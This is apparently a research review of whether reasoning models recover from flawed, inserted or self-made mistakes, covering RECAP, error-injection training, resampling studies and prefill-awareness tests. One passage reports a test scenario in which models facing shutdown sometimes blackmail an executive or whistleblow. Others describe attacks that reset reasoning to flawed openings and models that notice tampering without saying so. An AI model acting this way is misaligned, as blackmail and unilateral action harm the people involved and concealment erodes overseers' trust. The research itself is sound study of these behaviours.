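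Peng and colleagues trained R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-14B on 5,000 prompts, including 3,000 mathematics questions with no flawed opening. Compared with ordinary RL on the same prompts, RECAP improved safety scores by 12.3% on openly harmful requests and 21.0% on disguised ones, and helpfulness on harmless requests by 7.8%. When the tests also began with flawed reasoning, safety on the 313 questions was 24% higher than with the other methods. Accuracy on mathematics did not fall.

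The openings came from R1-Qwen-7B in training and R1-Qwen-1.5B in testing, so the benefit doesn't depend on one model's wording. Peng and colleagues also report that the trained models re-examined their reasoning more often and stayed safe when an attacker reset their reasoning to a flawed opening several times.

Recovery in RECAP is more like ignoring a distraction than finding an arithmetic mistake, because the model can often recognise a harmful request by rereading it, whatever its reasoning has assumed. RECAP is therefore good evidence that RL can teach a model to reject a misleading start to its reasoning, but it provides little evidence about subtle errors in a long calculation.

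### Do models learn from their own failures?

As a hypothesis for their result, Li and Goyal give the usual explanation of why RL helps, which is that it exposes models to failed attempts and "explicitly rewards recovery". The claim about rewarding recovery overstates what the training does, since an attempt that recovers from a mistake earns the same reward as one that never made a mistake.

A small calculation shows how weak the incentive to repair can be. Suppose a model slips in a share s of its attempts and repairs a share r of the slips. Its accuracy is

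1 − s(1 − r)

If the slip rate s is 30% and the repair rate r is 50%, accuracy is 85%. Raising the repair rate by 10 points would lift accuracy to 88%, while cutting the slip rate by 10 points would lift it to 90%. On an easy question with a slip rate of 5%, raising the repair rate by 10 points adds only half a point. If every attempt instead begins with the slip already in place, accuracy equals r, so each point gained in the repair rate adds a point of accuracy. Training from flawed openings therefore makes the reward depend entirely on recovery, whereas in ordinary RL recovery strongly affects the reward only when slips are common.

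The results so far fit this explanation poorly. If encountering failures were enough to teach recovery, RL on questions that the model fails half the time should teach more of it than RL on questions it nearly always solves. But in the failed-opening experiment, the model trained on medium questions did, if anything, slightly worse after its own failed openings. Practice on its own failures should also help a model most with the kinds of errors it makes itself. But the large gains from ordinary RL were on distractions, which are text about a different question and unlike anything the model would normally write at that point.

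Training also worked in RECAP, where the flawed openings came from a different model. In both RECAP and the failed-opening experiment, the model started from a bad opening and earned the reward only by recovering from it. That requirement is more likely to be what teaches recovery than the mere presence of failures in the training data.

The gains from ordinary RL after distillation therefore have no settled explanation. RL may tie a model more closely to its question, because an attempt that drifts away from the question gets no reward. Or it may let a student model drop habits it copied from a fragile teacher. Li and Goyal leave the mechanism to later work. Researchers could learn much about it from finished training runs by counting how many of the rewarded attempts contained a mistake that the model repaired. If there were hardly any, the models can't have learned recovery from their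 own repairs.

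## Can supervised training on inserted mistakes teach recovery?

RL takes a lot of compute because the model has to write many complete attempts at every question. Ordinary SFT on examples that contain mistakes and their repairs might teach recovery with less compute. Engineers have used a similar method to counter exposure bias in self-driving cars. After one driving program drifted until its car straddled the lane boundary, its developers randomly shifted the camera's position in the training data and taught the program to steer back. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tried this kind of training on reasoning traces, and it mostly failed.

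### Planting an error and its repair

Their example is 1234 × 5678. A correct trace multiplies 1234 by 8, 7, 6 and 5 in turn and then adds up the results, starting with 9872 + 86380 = 96252. To plant an error, a program replaces one step with three:

1. a wrong step, here the same addition with the result 106252
2. the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake"
3. the original, correct step.

Training then works like ordinary SFT, except that the loss ignores the wrong step. If w_j is 0 for the tokens of the wrong step and 1 for all others, the loss is

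−Σ w_j × log p(token j | question, earlier tokens)

As in RECAP, this masking prevents training from reinforcing the mistake. The wrong step stays in the model's context, so the model learns to follow it by admitting the mistake and correcting it.

Four out of five training traces contained no errors, and the rest contained between one and four at random places. To make the errors realistic, Wu and colleagues trained models on clean traces, studied the mistakes these models made and wrote a program that imitates those mistakes. Half of the errors in additions were carrying errors, and most of the others changed one or two digits.

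The second task was Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid, limited to puzzles that a player can solve by repeatedly filling a cell that has only one possible digit. Half of the planted errors were invalid moves, such as repeating a digit in a row, and the other half filled a cell that still had several possible digits. Planting only invalid moves did not teach the models to correct any errors.

For each task, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, once on clean traces and once on the mixture. Training on the mixture improved accuracy by less than 5 points on 1,000 new multiplication problems. On Sudoku, it added about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and nothing for Gemma.

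### Planted errors and natural ones

To measure recovery, Wu and colleagues cut a trace just after its first error and let the error-trained model continue. They counted the error as flagged if the model's next step was the admission, and as corrected if the step after that was right. The errors came either from the injection program or from the sister model trained on clean traces, whose mistakes stand in for the error-trained model's own.

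Qwen flagged 94% of the planted errors in Sudoku but only 8% of the natural ones. In multiplication, Gemma flagged 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. Qwen did best with natural errors in multiplication, flagging 78%, but it corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of the planted errors. It often flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again.

The paper is inconsistent about how often models repeated the original error. It reports that Qwen did so in 25% of the cases it failed to correct, but also that models almost always did so when they flagged an error without correcting it. Flagged but uncorrected errors made up 63% of failures (38 of 60 percentage points), so the two statements can't both be right.

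Wu and colleagues tested whether unrealistic planted errors could explain the gap. They took 100 traces with natural mistakes from each model, cut each trace just before the mistake, and had the program generate 10,000 errors for that step. In 95 to 99% of cases, at least one exactly matched the model's own error. They conclude that it is not enough for the planted errors to include the model's own, and that training has to target the specific mistakes a model makes in context.

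However, the coverage check doesn't account for where the errors fall. It shows that the program could have produced the model's mistake if it had picked that step, but the program picks steps at random during training. After clean training, Qwen solved 92% of the multiplication problems. Each trace has seven calculations, so Qwen gets about 99% of individual calculations right (0.92^(1/7) = 0.988). Nearly every planted error is therefore in a step that Qwen can do, and Qwen can detect the error by comparing the written result with the one it would have written itself.

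When Qwen made the mistake itself, it would write the same wrong result again, so the comparison finds no difference and a second try gives the same number. This would explain both the missed errors and the repeated ones, but it is an inference. Wu and colleagues leave the mechanism open, though they too suggest that the wrong step still looks most likely to the model. Planting a different error in exactly the steps where a model goes wrong would test this explanation. If the explanation is correct, the model should flag the planted error and then "correct" it to its own wrong answer.

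Overall accuracy is a poor measure of recovery in these experiments. Qwen failed only 8% of multiplication problems after clean training, so even repairing 40% of its mistakes would add only about 3 points. On Sudoku, Qwen gained about 10 points while flagging 8% of natural errors. Repairing those errors could have added at most 8 points, so training on planted errors must also have helped in some other way, unless Qwen caught mistakes later than the one step that Wu and colleagues checked.

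Wu and colleagues also argue that their results help explain why RL has been uniquely effective at teaching self-correction. But they didn't run RL on either task, and in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, ordinary RL did not improve a model's recovery from its own failed openings.

### Why this matters for recovery tests

In Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen caught almost every inserted Sudoku error but did worse on natural ones. A better score on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that training has improved recovery from natural errors, especially if the same program produced the errors for training and testing.

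Other training studies also test models on inserted errors. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to insert mistakes into traces by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It treats a higher success rate on these traces as a sign that the trained model detects errors as it reasons. Tsui reduced the blind spot by 76% through fine-tuning, also measured on supplied errors. Neither study trained on its test errors, so their models are less likely to have learned only how one program makes mistakes. But these scores don't show that the models catch their own mistakes.

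Ordinary models seem to be very bad at recognizing their own mistakes. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four open models state their confidence after each step of mathematics problems. Their confidence barely distinguished wrong steps from correct ones, with AUROCs between 0.500 and 0.561. When Theron inserted doubt after correct steps, the models abandoned valid reasoning, and the share of problems they solved fell by up to 22.8 percentage points. Teaching a model to announce mistakes could therefore do harm if it announces them after correct steps. Wu and colleagues did not count how often models admitted mistakes they had not made.

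A model can also learn to attempt corrections without getting better at them. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that start off topic, admit it and then answer properly, with the off-topic part masked. With more of these examples in the training data, the model made second attempts more often, but its success rate did not rise. The test kept pushing the model's hidden states off topic while it wrote, which may have limited the quality of its corrections.

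Training on inserted mistakes may work better earlier in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that pretraining on school-level math problems with mistakes, each immediately followed by its correction, raises accuracy, and that the resulting models still rarely make mistakes. Wu and colleagues started from finished models, which could be one reason their result differs.

### Training on the model's own failed attempts

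Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, do without an injection program. They had R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-14B attempt each of about 3,000 hard mathematics questions eight times. They cut each failed attempt in half, sampled five continuations from the cut and kept those that reached the right answer. For each one they kept, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(ỹ_j | x, y_<t, ỹ_<j), summed over j = 1 to m

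- x is the question.
- y_<t is the failed attempt up to the cut at step t.
- ỹ_1 to ỹ_m are the tokens of the new continuation, and ỹ_<j are those before token j.
- P_θ is the probability the model gives a token, where θ stands for its parameters.

The sum covers only the new continuation, so the loss masks the failed opening, as Wu and colleagues masked their planted errors. But here the model wrote both the opening and the continuation. If a failed opening on the two-digit problem contained the equation 500 + N = 9N − 20, training would reinforce any continuation that reached 64, whether it corrected the equation or started again.

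Chen and colleagues compared this with SFT on the model's own successful attempts, using 6,000 traces for each method. On a 2025 mathematics competition, R1-Qwen-7B scored 30.0% before training, 34.7% after training on successes and 37.5% after training on recoveries. R1-Qwen-14B scored 40.0%, 43.3% and 45.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so both advantages over training on successes amount to less than one problem, although the scores are averages over 32 attempts at each problem.

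It is uncertain how many of the training examples show a recovery. Chen and colleagues describe the failed openings as likely to contain errors, but they did not check. They keep only the continuations that succeed, which favours openings without errors, because a continuation is more likely to succeed if the original mistake came after the cut. Suppose half of the openings contain a mistake, and continuations succeed 10% of the time from those and 60% from sound ones. Then only one in seven of the continuations they keep would start from an opening with a mistake.

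The method also draws its examples only from questions that the model failed at least once, whereas the successful attempts include questions it always solves, so harder training questions could explain some of the gain. Chen and colleagues did not test recovery directly. On another competition, their model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the model trained on successes. This shows that their model admitted mistakes more often, but not that it corrected more of them.

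They also argue that training on successes stops helping as the data grows, while their method keeps improving. With 10,000 successful traces instead of 8,000, accuracy on the 2025 competition fell from 35.3% to 30.0%. But accuracy with their method fell similarly, from 40.0% to 33.3%, when it used only the first round of recoveries. Their method avoided this drop only with a second round, made from attempts that had also failed in the first.

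Three other studies suggest that using a model's own errors is not sufficient:

- Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on verified corrections. The models learned to predict the corrections but did not reliably produce them in their own writing. None of the variants improved recovery from openings that contained an error, and larger amounts of correction data could lower accuracy elsewhere.
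- In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), SFT on pairs of wrong and right answers to the same question improved second attempts by only 1.8%. The fine-tuned models made timid edits to their first answers.
- Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, had a teacher model supply next-token probabilities for the student's own attempts. When they used only problems the student often failed, accuracy fell in all eight set-ups they counted. Their explanation is that a teacher that reads a wrong opening tends to continue it.

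The drop in all eight set-ups is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them share a test of 30 problems, on which the untrained student scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% in three runs. If the untrained student did unusually well in a baseline run, several set-ups would look worse at once. Still, the explanation is based on a real difference from Chen and colleagues' method, which keeps only continuations that reach the right answer.

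### A trained action for going back

In all these methods, the mistake stays in the text and the model has to recover from it in what it writes next. A model can instead learn a special action that returns it to an earlier point. *SequenceMatch* (2023) added a backspace action and taught it by occasionally inserting a random wrong token followed by a backspace. The paper acknowledges that training therefore differs from use, since the model's own mistakes are not random tokens. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) taught models to use a backtracking token by adding wrong steps to correct partial solutions.

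*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its own mistakes. The model writes one numbered step at a time. It first trains on correct solutions, then explores from partial solutions while an exact checker labels each step. It learns to respond to a failed branch with a backtracking action that gives the number of the step to return to and a reason. Exploration and training alternate, so later examples contain the mistakes the model makes after earlier training.

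When the model goes back, a program deletes the abandoned branch from its context. Without a reminder that the branch failed, the model may take the same wrong step again, so the program inserts a short note with the reason for the failure, the branch's first step and its last, wrong step. Beresnev and colleagues put notes in the same format into the training examples, each followed by a correct next step, so that the notes would not be unfamiliar to the model when it needed to recover.

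The gains over SFT on correct solutions alone were large. The figures are the share of problems solved, in per cent:

| Task | Model | Correct solutions only | With failures and backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a path through a hidden graph | Qwen3-0.6B | 3.8 | 76.5 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | Qwen3-4B | 65 | 82 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | Qwen3-4B | 48 | 66 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | Qwen3-4B | 29.4 | 50.4 |

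Recovery explains only part of the improvement. In Blocksworld, about 11% of the model's successes on tasks that the comparison model couldn't solve involved backtracking, so most of the gain came from choosing better steps in the first place. In the hidden graph, the model sees when it has reached a dead end, so the task tests whether it returns to the right place more than whether it notices a mistake. More training on failed branches made Sudoku backtracking more accurate but usually lowered the share of puzzles solved.

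### Does the source of the errors explain the results?

These studies can't show whether a model's own errors teach recovery better than planted ones, because too much else differs:

| Study | Source of the errors | Tasks | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Program | Multiplication, Sudoku | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Poor transfer to natural errors |
| Chen and colleagues | Model's failed attempts | Competition mathematics, other benchmarks | Distilled reasoning models, 7 and 14 billion | Higher accuracy, recovery not tested |
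| Qiu and Agarwal | Model's own errors | Mathematics | Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion | No better recovery |
| Beresnev and colleagues | Model's own failed branches | Graphs, Sudoku, Blocksworld | Qwen3, 0.6 and 4 billion | Higher accuracy, useful backtracking |

Beresnev and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of whose mistakes a model learns from. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on all the examples that the alternating process had collected, so it learned from mistakes that another copy had made. The fresh copy solved 69% of mixed Sudoku puzzles, compared with 82% for the copy that had made the mistakes. With a different way of exploring, the fresh copy solved 74% and the other copy 81%, but on the hardest puzzles they solved 55% and 54%, so the advantage was not consistent. The two copies also saw the examples in a different order and for a different number of passes, either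 of which could have produced the gap.

Wu and colleagues could run a cleaner experiment on multiplication and Sudoku by training on the clean-trained model's own mistakes, each followed by the admission and the correct step. They decided against training on the model's own errors because this would require an accurate checker and come close to RL. But they already check each step exactly in these two tasks, and the training would still be SFT. If the task, model, masking and number of errors stayed the same, any difference in how often the model corrects natural errors would come from the source of the training errors and where they occur.

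## Do inserted mistakes stand in for the mistakes models make themselves?

A model may recover from an inserted mistake only because the mistake stands out from the surrounding text, or fail because it has never seen such text in the middle of its own reasoning. Neither result shows how the model handles its own mistakes, which follow from its earlier lines and were a likely next step when it wrote them. There is some evidence that models handle inserted mistakes and their own differently. Wu and colleagues' models caught inserted mistakes far more often than natural ones, and the small models in Tsui's check corrected few of their own.

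### Sentences the model would write itself

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared off-policy insertions with on-policy ones, which the model could plausibly have written at that point. They count a sentence as off-policy even if the same model wrote it in a different context. By this definition, all of Li and Goyal's distractions are off-policy, including those the tested model wrote itself. So when Li and Goyal found that models recovered equally often from their own distractions and from other models', they were comparing two kinds of off-policy text.

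The main experiment was about decisions rather than mathematics. In one scenario, an AI assistant at a company reads emails revealing that an executive will shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Open reasoning models sometimes threaten to expose him. In a second scenario, the private information leads to whistleblowing. The experimenters inserted sentences that might change the model's mind, such as doubts, ethical reminders and suggestions to pause. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, or came from another model's traces or from the same model's traces in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, the model wrote a batch of candidate next sentences, and the experimenters used a measure of similarity in meaning to select those that expressed the intended thought.

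The off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models blackmailed or exposed anyone, while the on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

A model receives only the text, so a handwritten sentence would have the same effect as an identical resampled one. Any difference must come from what the sentences say and how well they fit the preceding text. In one example, the model has been wondering whether the executive's lover might have his passcode, and it drops the idea after the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative." The handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could follow almost anything, and in another example the model ignores it. Resampled sentences may therefore have more effect partly because they are more specific. A software agent that used the model's token probabilities to choose high-probability sentences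 still wrote less effective ones than resampling produced.

The immediate effects differed much less than the final ones. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan within the next few words after 67% of the on-policy sentences and 62 to 65% of the off-policy ones. Many off-policy sentences must therefore have diverted the model only briefly. Macar and colleagues suggest that artificial edits trigger error correction. If handwritten wrong steps also trigger it, a high recovery rate may reflect how easily a model discards text that doesn't fit.

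Results on mathematics problems support this worry less clearly. There, models ignored 9% of handwritten sentences and 32% of resampled ones. The authors suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. The inserted sentences were also doubts and pauses, which prompt a model to check its work, whereas a mistake gives it something to build on. The experiment shows that the source of an insertion can matter a great deal, but not whether handwritten mistakes make recovery look better or worse than it is.

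### Resampling step by step

Macar and colleagues also use resampling to measure how much a single sentence matters:

1. The model writes a complete trace, which the experimenters split into sentences.
2. For each sentence, they keep everything before it and draw 100 new continuations from that point.
3. They set aside continuations whose new sentence means roughly the same as the original.
4. They compare the outcomes of the remaining continuations with the outcomes when the original sentence stays in place.

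The measure of importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of outcomes:

importance = Σ p′(a) × log( p′(a) / p(a) )

Here p′(a) is the probability of outcome a when the sentence is replaced, and p(a) is its probability when the sentence is kept. Suppose the sentence is the wrong equation 500 + N = 9N − 20 from the two-digit problem. If the model answers 64 in 50% of continuations that keep the equation and 90% of those that replace it, the importance is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. A sentence with no effect scores 0. The score is positive whether a sentence helps or harms, so when answers are simply right or wrong, the 40-point difference is easier to interpret.

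Removing a sentence once may not remove the idea, because the model can write it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore search each new continuation for a close match, resample from there, and repeat until no match appears. They call the number of rounds the sentence's resilience. The same count could show whether a mistake is a slip, which the model rarely repeats, or a misconception, which it keeps repeating.

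Resampling could also supply on-policy mistakes for a recovery test. An experimenter would draw many versions of the next step, keep the wrong ones and let the model continue from each. These mistakes would occur in steps the model gets wrong by itself, unlike most of Wu and colleagues' planted errors. But a model that gets 99% of its steps right needs about 100 draws to produce one mistake at a typical step, and a person or a program has to check every draw.

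Measuring the importance of every sentence takes even more computation. Macar and colleagues used 20 traces per model with 100 continuations per sentence, so traces of 100 sentences would need 200,000 continuations for each model. Von Recum and colleagues drew about 170,000 per model in their mathematics test, but that was enough to cover 600 problems. Macar and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the computation it needs, and they suggest concentrating on the positions that matter most.

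### Reasoning that drifts towards a wrong answer

Macar and colleagues also had a model write misleading reasoning in its own style. They gave R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong option, and chose 40 questions on which the hint made that option at least 10 points more likely. For each question, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, kept the first few sentences of the trace and drew 100 continuations. They repeated this with longer and longer openings.

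The model gave the hinted answer more often when the experimenters kept more of the trace. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible, and the model did not immediately backtrack. The hinted traces also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often. Such reasoning has no single false statement to reject, so a model that recovers well from one wrong equation may still follow it. But the experimenters chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, so some increase towards the end was inevitable.

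### Can a model tell that somebody altered its text?

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models recognise inserted text as foreign. They used everyday preference questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option in one of three places: in reasoning before the reply, at the start of the reply, or as a complete earlier reply. If the model returned to its usual preference, they called this resistance, which corresponds to recovery in an error-injection test. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had written all the earlier text itself, and it had to answer without reasoning.

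Claude Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of the insertions in its reasoning, 35% of those at the start of its reply and 9% of the invented earlier replies. It never flagged unaltered text. For insertions in the reasoning, the published figures give this breakdown, in per cent of all trials:

| | Returned to its preference | Followed the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Said the text had been altered | 24 | 11 |
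| Said the text was its own | 25 | 40 |

About half the recoveries therefore came without any detection. Opus returned to its preference about two thirds of the time when it detected the insertion and about 40% of the time when it didn't, but this doesn't show that detection caused the recovery. The question about authorship came last, so a model that had reversed itself could take the contradiction between its reasoning and its answer as a sign of tampering. In a separate analysis, about 16% of Opus's explanations for flagging altered reasoning cited such a contradiction.

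A more important cue was the visible thinking tag that the experimenters typed at the start of the reply. They used it because the interfaces of closed models didn't let them write into the real reasoning trace. Opus rarely writes such a tag when answering casual questions, and 97% of its explanations for flagging altered reasoning cited unusual structure, chiefly this tag. The 35% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would notice a wrong step in its real trace.

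Wang and colleagues separated style from content by having other models reword the insertions. Another model's wording multiplied Opus's odds of detecting an insertion by 4.7 but had no clear effect on its odds of resisting it. Opus's odds of resisting were 32 times as high when the text opposed its preference as when the text supported it. If the same holds for errors, another model's style alone probably does little to raise recovery scores.

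The effect of content is more troubling for error injection, because it suggests that models resist conclusions they would not have reached themselves. This would also explain Wu and colleagues' results. Matching the model's writing style perfectly would not remove this resistance, so recovery tests could overstate how well models recover from their own errors. Nobody has tested this directly, and the effect may not carry over from a preference for indie games to arithmetic.

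A model can also recover without recognizing that the text was inserted. In a further test with moral questions and statements about seeking power, Opus's resistance to altered reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while its ability to detect the alterations fell close to chance. Asked whether a visit to a licensing office was more pleasant with rude staff and a long wait, it continued an inserted passage arguing that it might be, then wrote "No wait, that's overthinking this" and corrected the argument as if it were its own mistake.

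Open reasoning models, whose real traces experimenters can edit, seem to notice few changes to their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B received mathematics problems along with the first half of their own reasoning. The prompt warned that the reasoning had been altered in half the trials. When "I'm a pirate!" replaced the last sentence, DeepSeek-R1 reported an alteration 42.2% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 1.4%. When another model had paraphrased the sentence, neither detected the change better than chance. Models may therefore fail to notice that a plausible wrong step in fluent prose, like those von Recum and colleagues inserted, is not their own, while scattered random characters are easier to notice.

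A model may notice tampering without mentioning it. Across 14 models and 38,808 continuations of ordinary conversations, Wang and colleagues found that models mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time, whether or not a reply had been replaced. When asked to estimate the chance of tampering, several of the same models did much better than guessing. With the most effective prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the reasoning insertions in the preference test. Reading continuations for complaints about inserted text is therefore a weak check on a recovery test.

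Asking a model directly whether it wrote a step can mislead, because models judge authorship partly by quality. On programming tasks, Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. A model that denies having written a wrong step may only have noticed that the step is wrong. To tell whether it recognized the insertion or only the error, an experimenter would have to ask the same question about a correct step inserted at the same place. Hidden formatting can also affect the answer: in one set of transcripts, the evaluation software had added invisible tags to some replies, and removing them changed how often models denied writing the text.

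When the model writing the insertions saw five of the tested model's own answers to imitate, Opus's detection rates fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero for the other two kinds. Resistance also fell, but by less. So some recoveries may depend on the insertion looking out of place, and imitating the tested model's answers is an easy way to at least reduce that effect.

### Continuing from a natural failure

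Tests that continue from a model's own failed attempts avoid inserted text. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, the success rate dropped sharply at some point in Qwen3-4B's failed traces. The drop roughly shows where the attempt went wrong, without anyone labeling the steps. But the drop may not mark a mistake, because a model can also fail by running out of tokens.

The experimenters kept the original token limit, so continuations from late cuts may have had too little room to restart the problem. Some of the original failures had also hit the limit before reaching an answer. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored only 5.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition in ordinary use, and the paper notes that the limit often truncated its long traces. When the experimenters cut suspect attempts at a learned position and added the instruction "Resolve this concisely", the score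 rose to 43.8%. Across three models, the method's lead over the best competing method shrank from 16.2 to 4.9 points when the token limit doubled.

These tests also suggest that results with correction cues may not carry over to natural failures. Adding "Wait" or a longer instruction inside the model's own text gave about the same success rate as simply letting the model continue. The same words worked much better in a new user message, even after the experimenters trained a program to choose the position for each method. In Tsui's experiments with supplied errors, "Wait" raised accuracy greatly. The results could differ because Tsui's models rarely wrote "Wait" by themselves, whereas the reasoning models here already do, or because the token limit prevented a longer second look.

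### Why failed traces are a biased sample

An experimenter who continues from a failed trace already knows how the original attempt ended. This makes the trace look worse than a fresh start even if it contains nothing a reader would call a mistake.

Let V₀ be the model's success rate on a question from the beginning. Cut all its attempts after the same number of tokens and continue each one under the original limit. Because the model draws every token from the text so far, stopping and restarting changes nothing on average, and the success rate over all the continuations is still V₀. Now divide the attempts by how they originally ended:

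V₀ = V₀ × S + (1 − V₀) × F

V₀ is the success rate from the question alone, S is the average success rate when continuing from attempts that succeeded, and F is the rate when continuing from attempts that failed. V₀ is the average of S and F, weighted by how often attempts succeed and fail, so F must be below V₀ whenever S is above it. If V₀ is 60% and S is 80%, then F must be (0.6 − 0.48) / 0.4, or 30%, which is half the rate from a fresh start. The untrained model in the failure-prefix conditioning experiment showed this pattern, doing worse after failed openings than from the question alone and better after successful ones.

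F approaches zero near the end of a failed trace because the model has usually settled on a wrong answer by then, so the curve is guaranteed to fall. The shape of the curve is more informative because a sudden drop suggests one decisive step, while a slow decline suggests many small ones. Cutting successful traces at the same points would show how unusual the drop is.

Failed traces also leave out the mistakes that the model repaired. Suppose that 40 attempts each contain one mistake, half of them easy to spot and half stubborn:

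| Kind of mistake | Attempts | Chance of repair | Repaired | Left in failed traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to spot | 20 | 95% | 19 | 1 |
| Stubborn | 20 | 55% | 11 | 9 |

Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes, one per trace, and has a 95% chance of repairing each of 20 and a 55% chance of repairing each of the other 20. On average, it repairs 30 of the 40, or 75%. The ten failed traces would contain one mistake of the first kind and nine of the second, so an experimenter who continued only those traces from just after each mistake would measure a repair rate of (1 × 95% + 9 × 55%) / 10, or 59%. Continuing from later points would lower the figure further, because the model would already have missed some chances to correct itself.

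Choosing the cut with the highest estimated success rate causes another error, this time in the model's favour, because the estimates are noisy. With 16 continuations per cut, an estimated success rate of 50% has a standard error of 12.5 points. If ten cuts all have a true success rate of 30%, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 48% on average. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* reports a best-case figure of this kind, based on the most successful position for each problem. A second set of continuations from the chosen cut would give an unbiased estimate of its success rate.

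Looking for mistakes in every trace, successful or not, largely removes the selection problem. The share of traces with a mistake that still end in the right answer measures natural recovery without any insertion or continuation, though it can include answers that never depended on the mistaken step. In multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles, a program can find the mistakes exactly, as Wu and colleagues' program did. In competition mathematics, someone has to read long traces and can easily overlook a mistake that the model corrected without comment, which would make natural recovery look worse than it is. Models also make different mistakes, so differences in their natural recovery rates partly reflect how hard those mistakes are to repair.

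### Which models these tests cover

Most of the evidence on recovery comes from open-weight models released in 2025 or earlier, such as QwQ-32B, the DeepSeek-R1 distillations and the Qwen3 family, whose reasoning traces experimenters can edit freely. How far they can edit a closed model's reasoning depends on the provider's interface.

Wang and colleagues tested prefilling on 75 combinations of model and provider, covering 14 developers. They ended a reply in the middle of a sentence, for example "I prefer coffee because I", and checked whether the model completed the sentence instead of starting again. Only 23 combinations did so in all three trials. That number can change, since a provider can add or withdraw prefilling without changing the model. After a further filter for stable preferences, eight models remained, from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

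An interface that allows prefilling may still not let experimenters write into the hidden reasoning. They can write inside a visible thinking tag instead, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't equivalent. Tsui's results for two Claude models likewise concern errors in the visible reply. Experimenters can also replace an earlier reply in a conversation, which works with many more models, but this tests whether a model corrects a finished answer, not whether it recovers partway through its reasoning. The developers of closed models can edit the real reasoning traces, so they could run the same tests that researchers run on open models.

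Inserted mistakes may be harder to interpret in newer models. In Wang and colleagues' conversation test, the AUROC for detecting replaced replies was 0.52 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.6. The pattern doesn't hold for every developer, as Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.59, below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.66. The test doesn't include the models Anthropic has released since Opus 4.6.

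Natural mistakes also take more samples to study as models improve. Finding one takes about ten times as many samples from a model that gets one step in 1,000 wrong as from a model that gets one in 100 wrong. Harder questions produce mistakes more often, but the model is also less likely to solve them after repairing a mistake.
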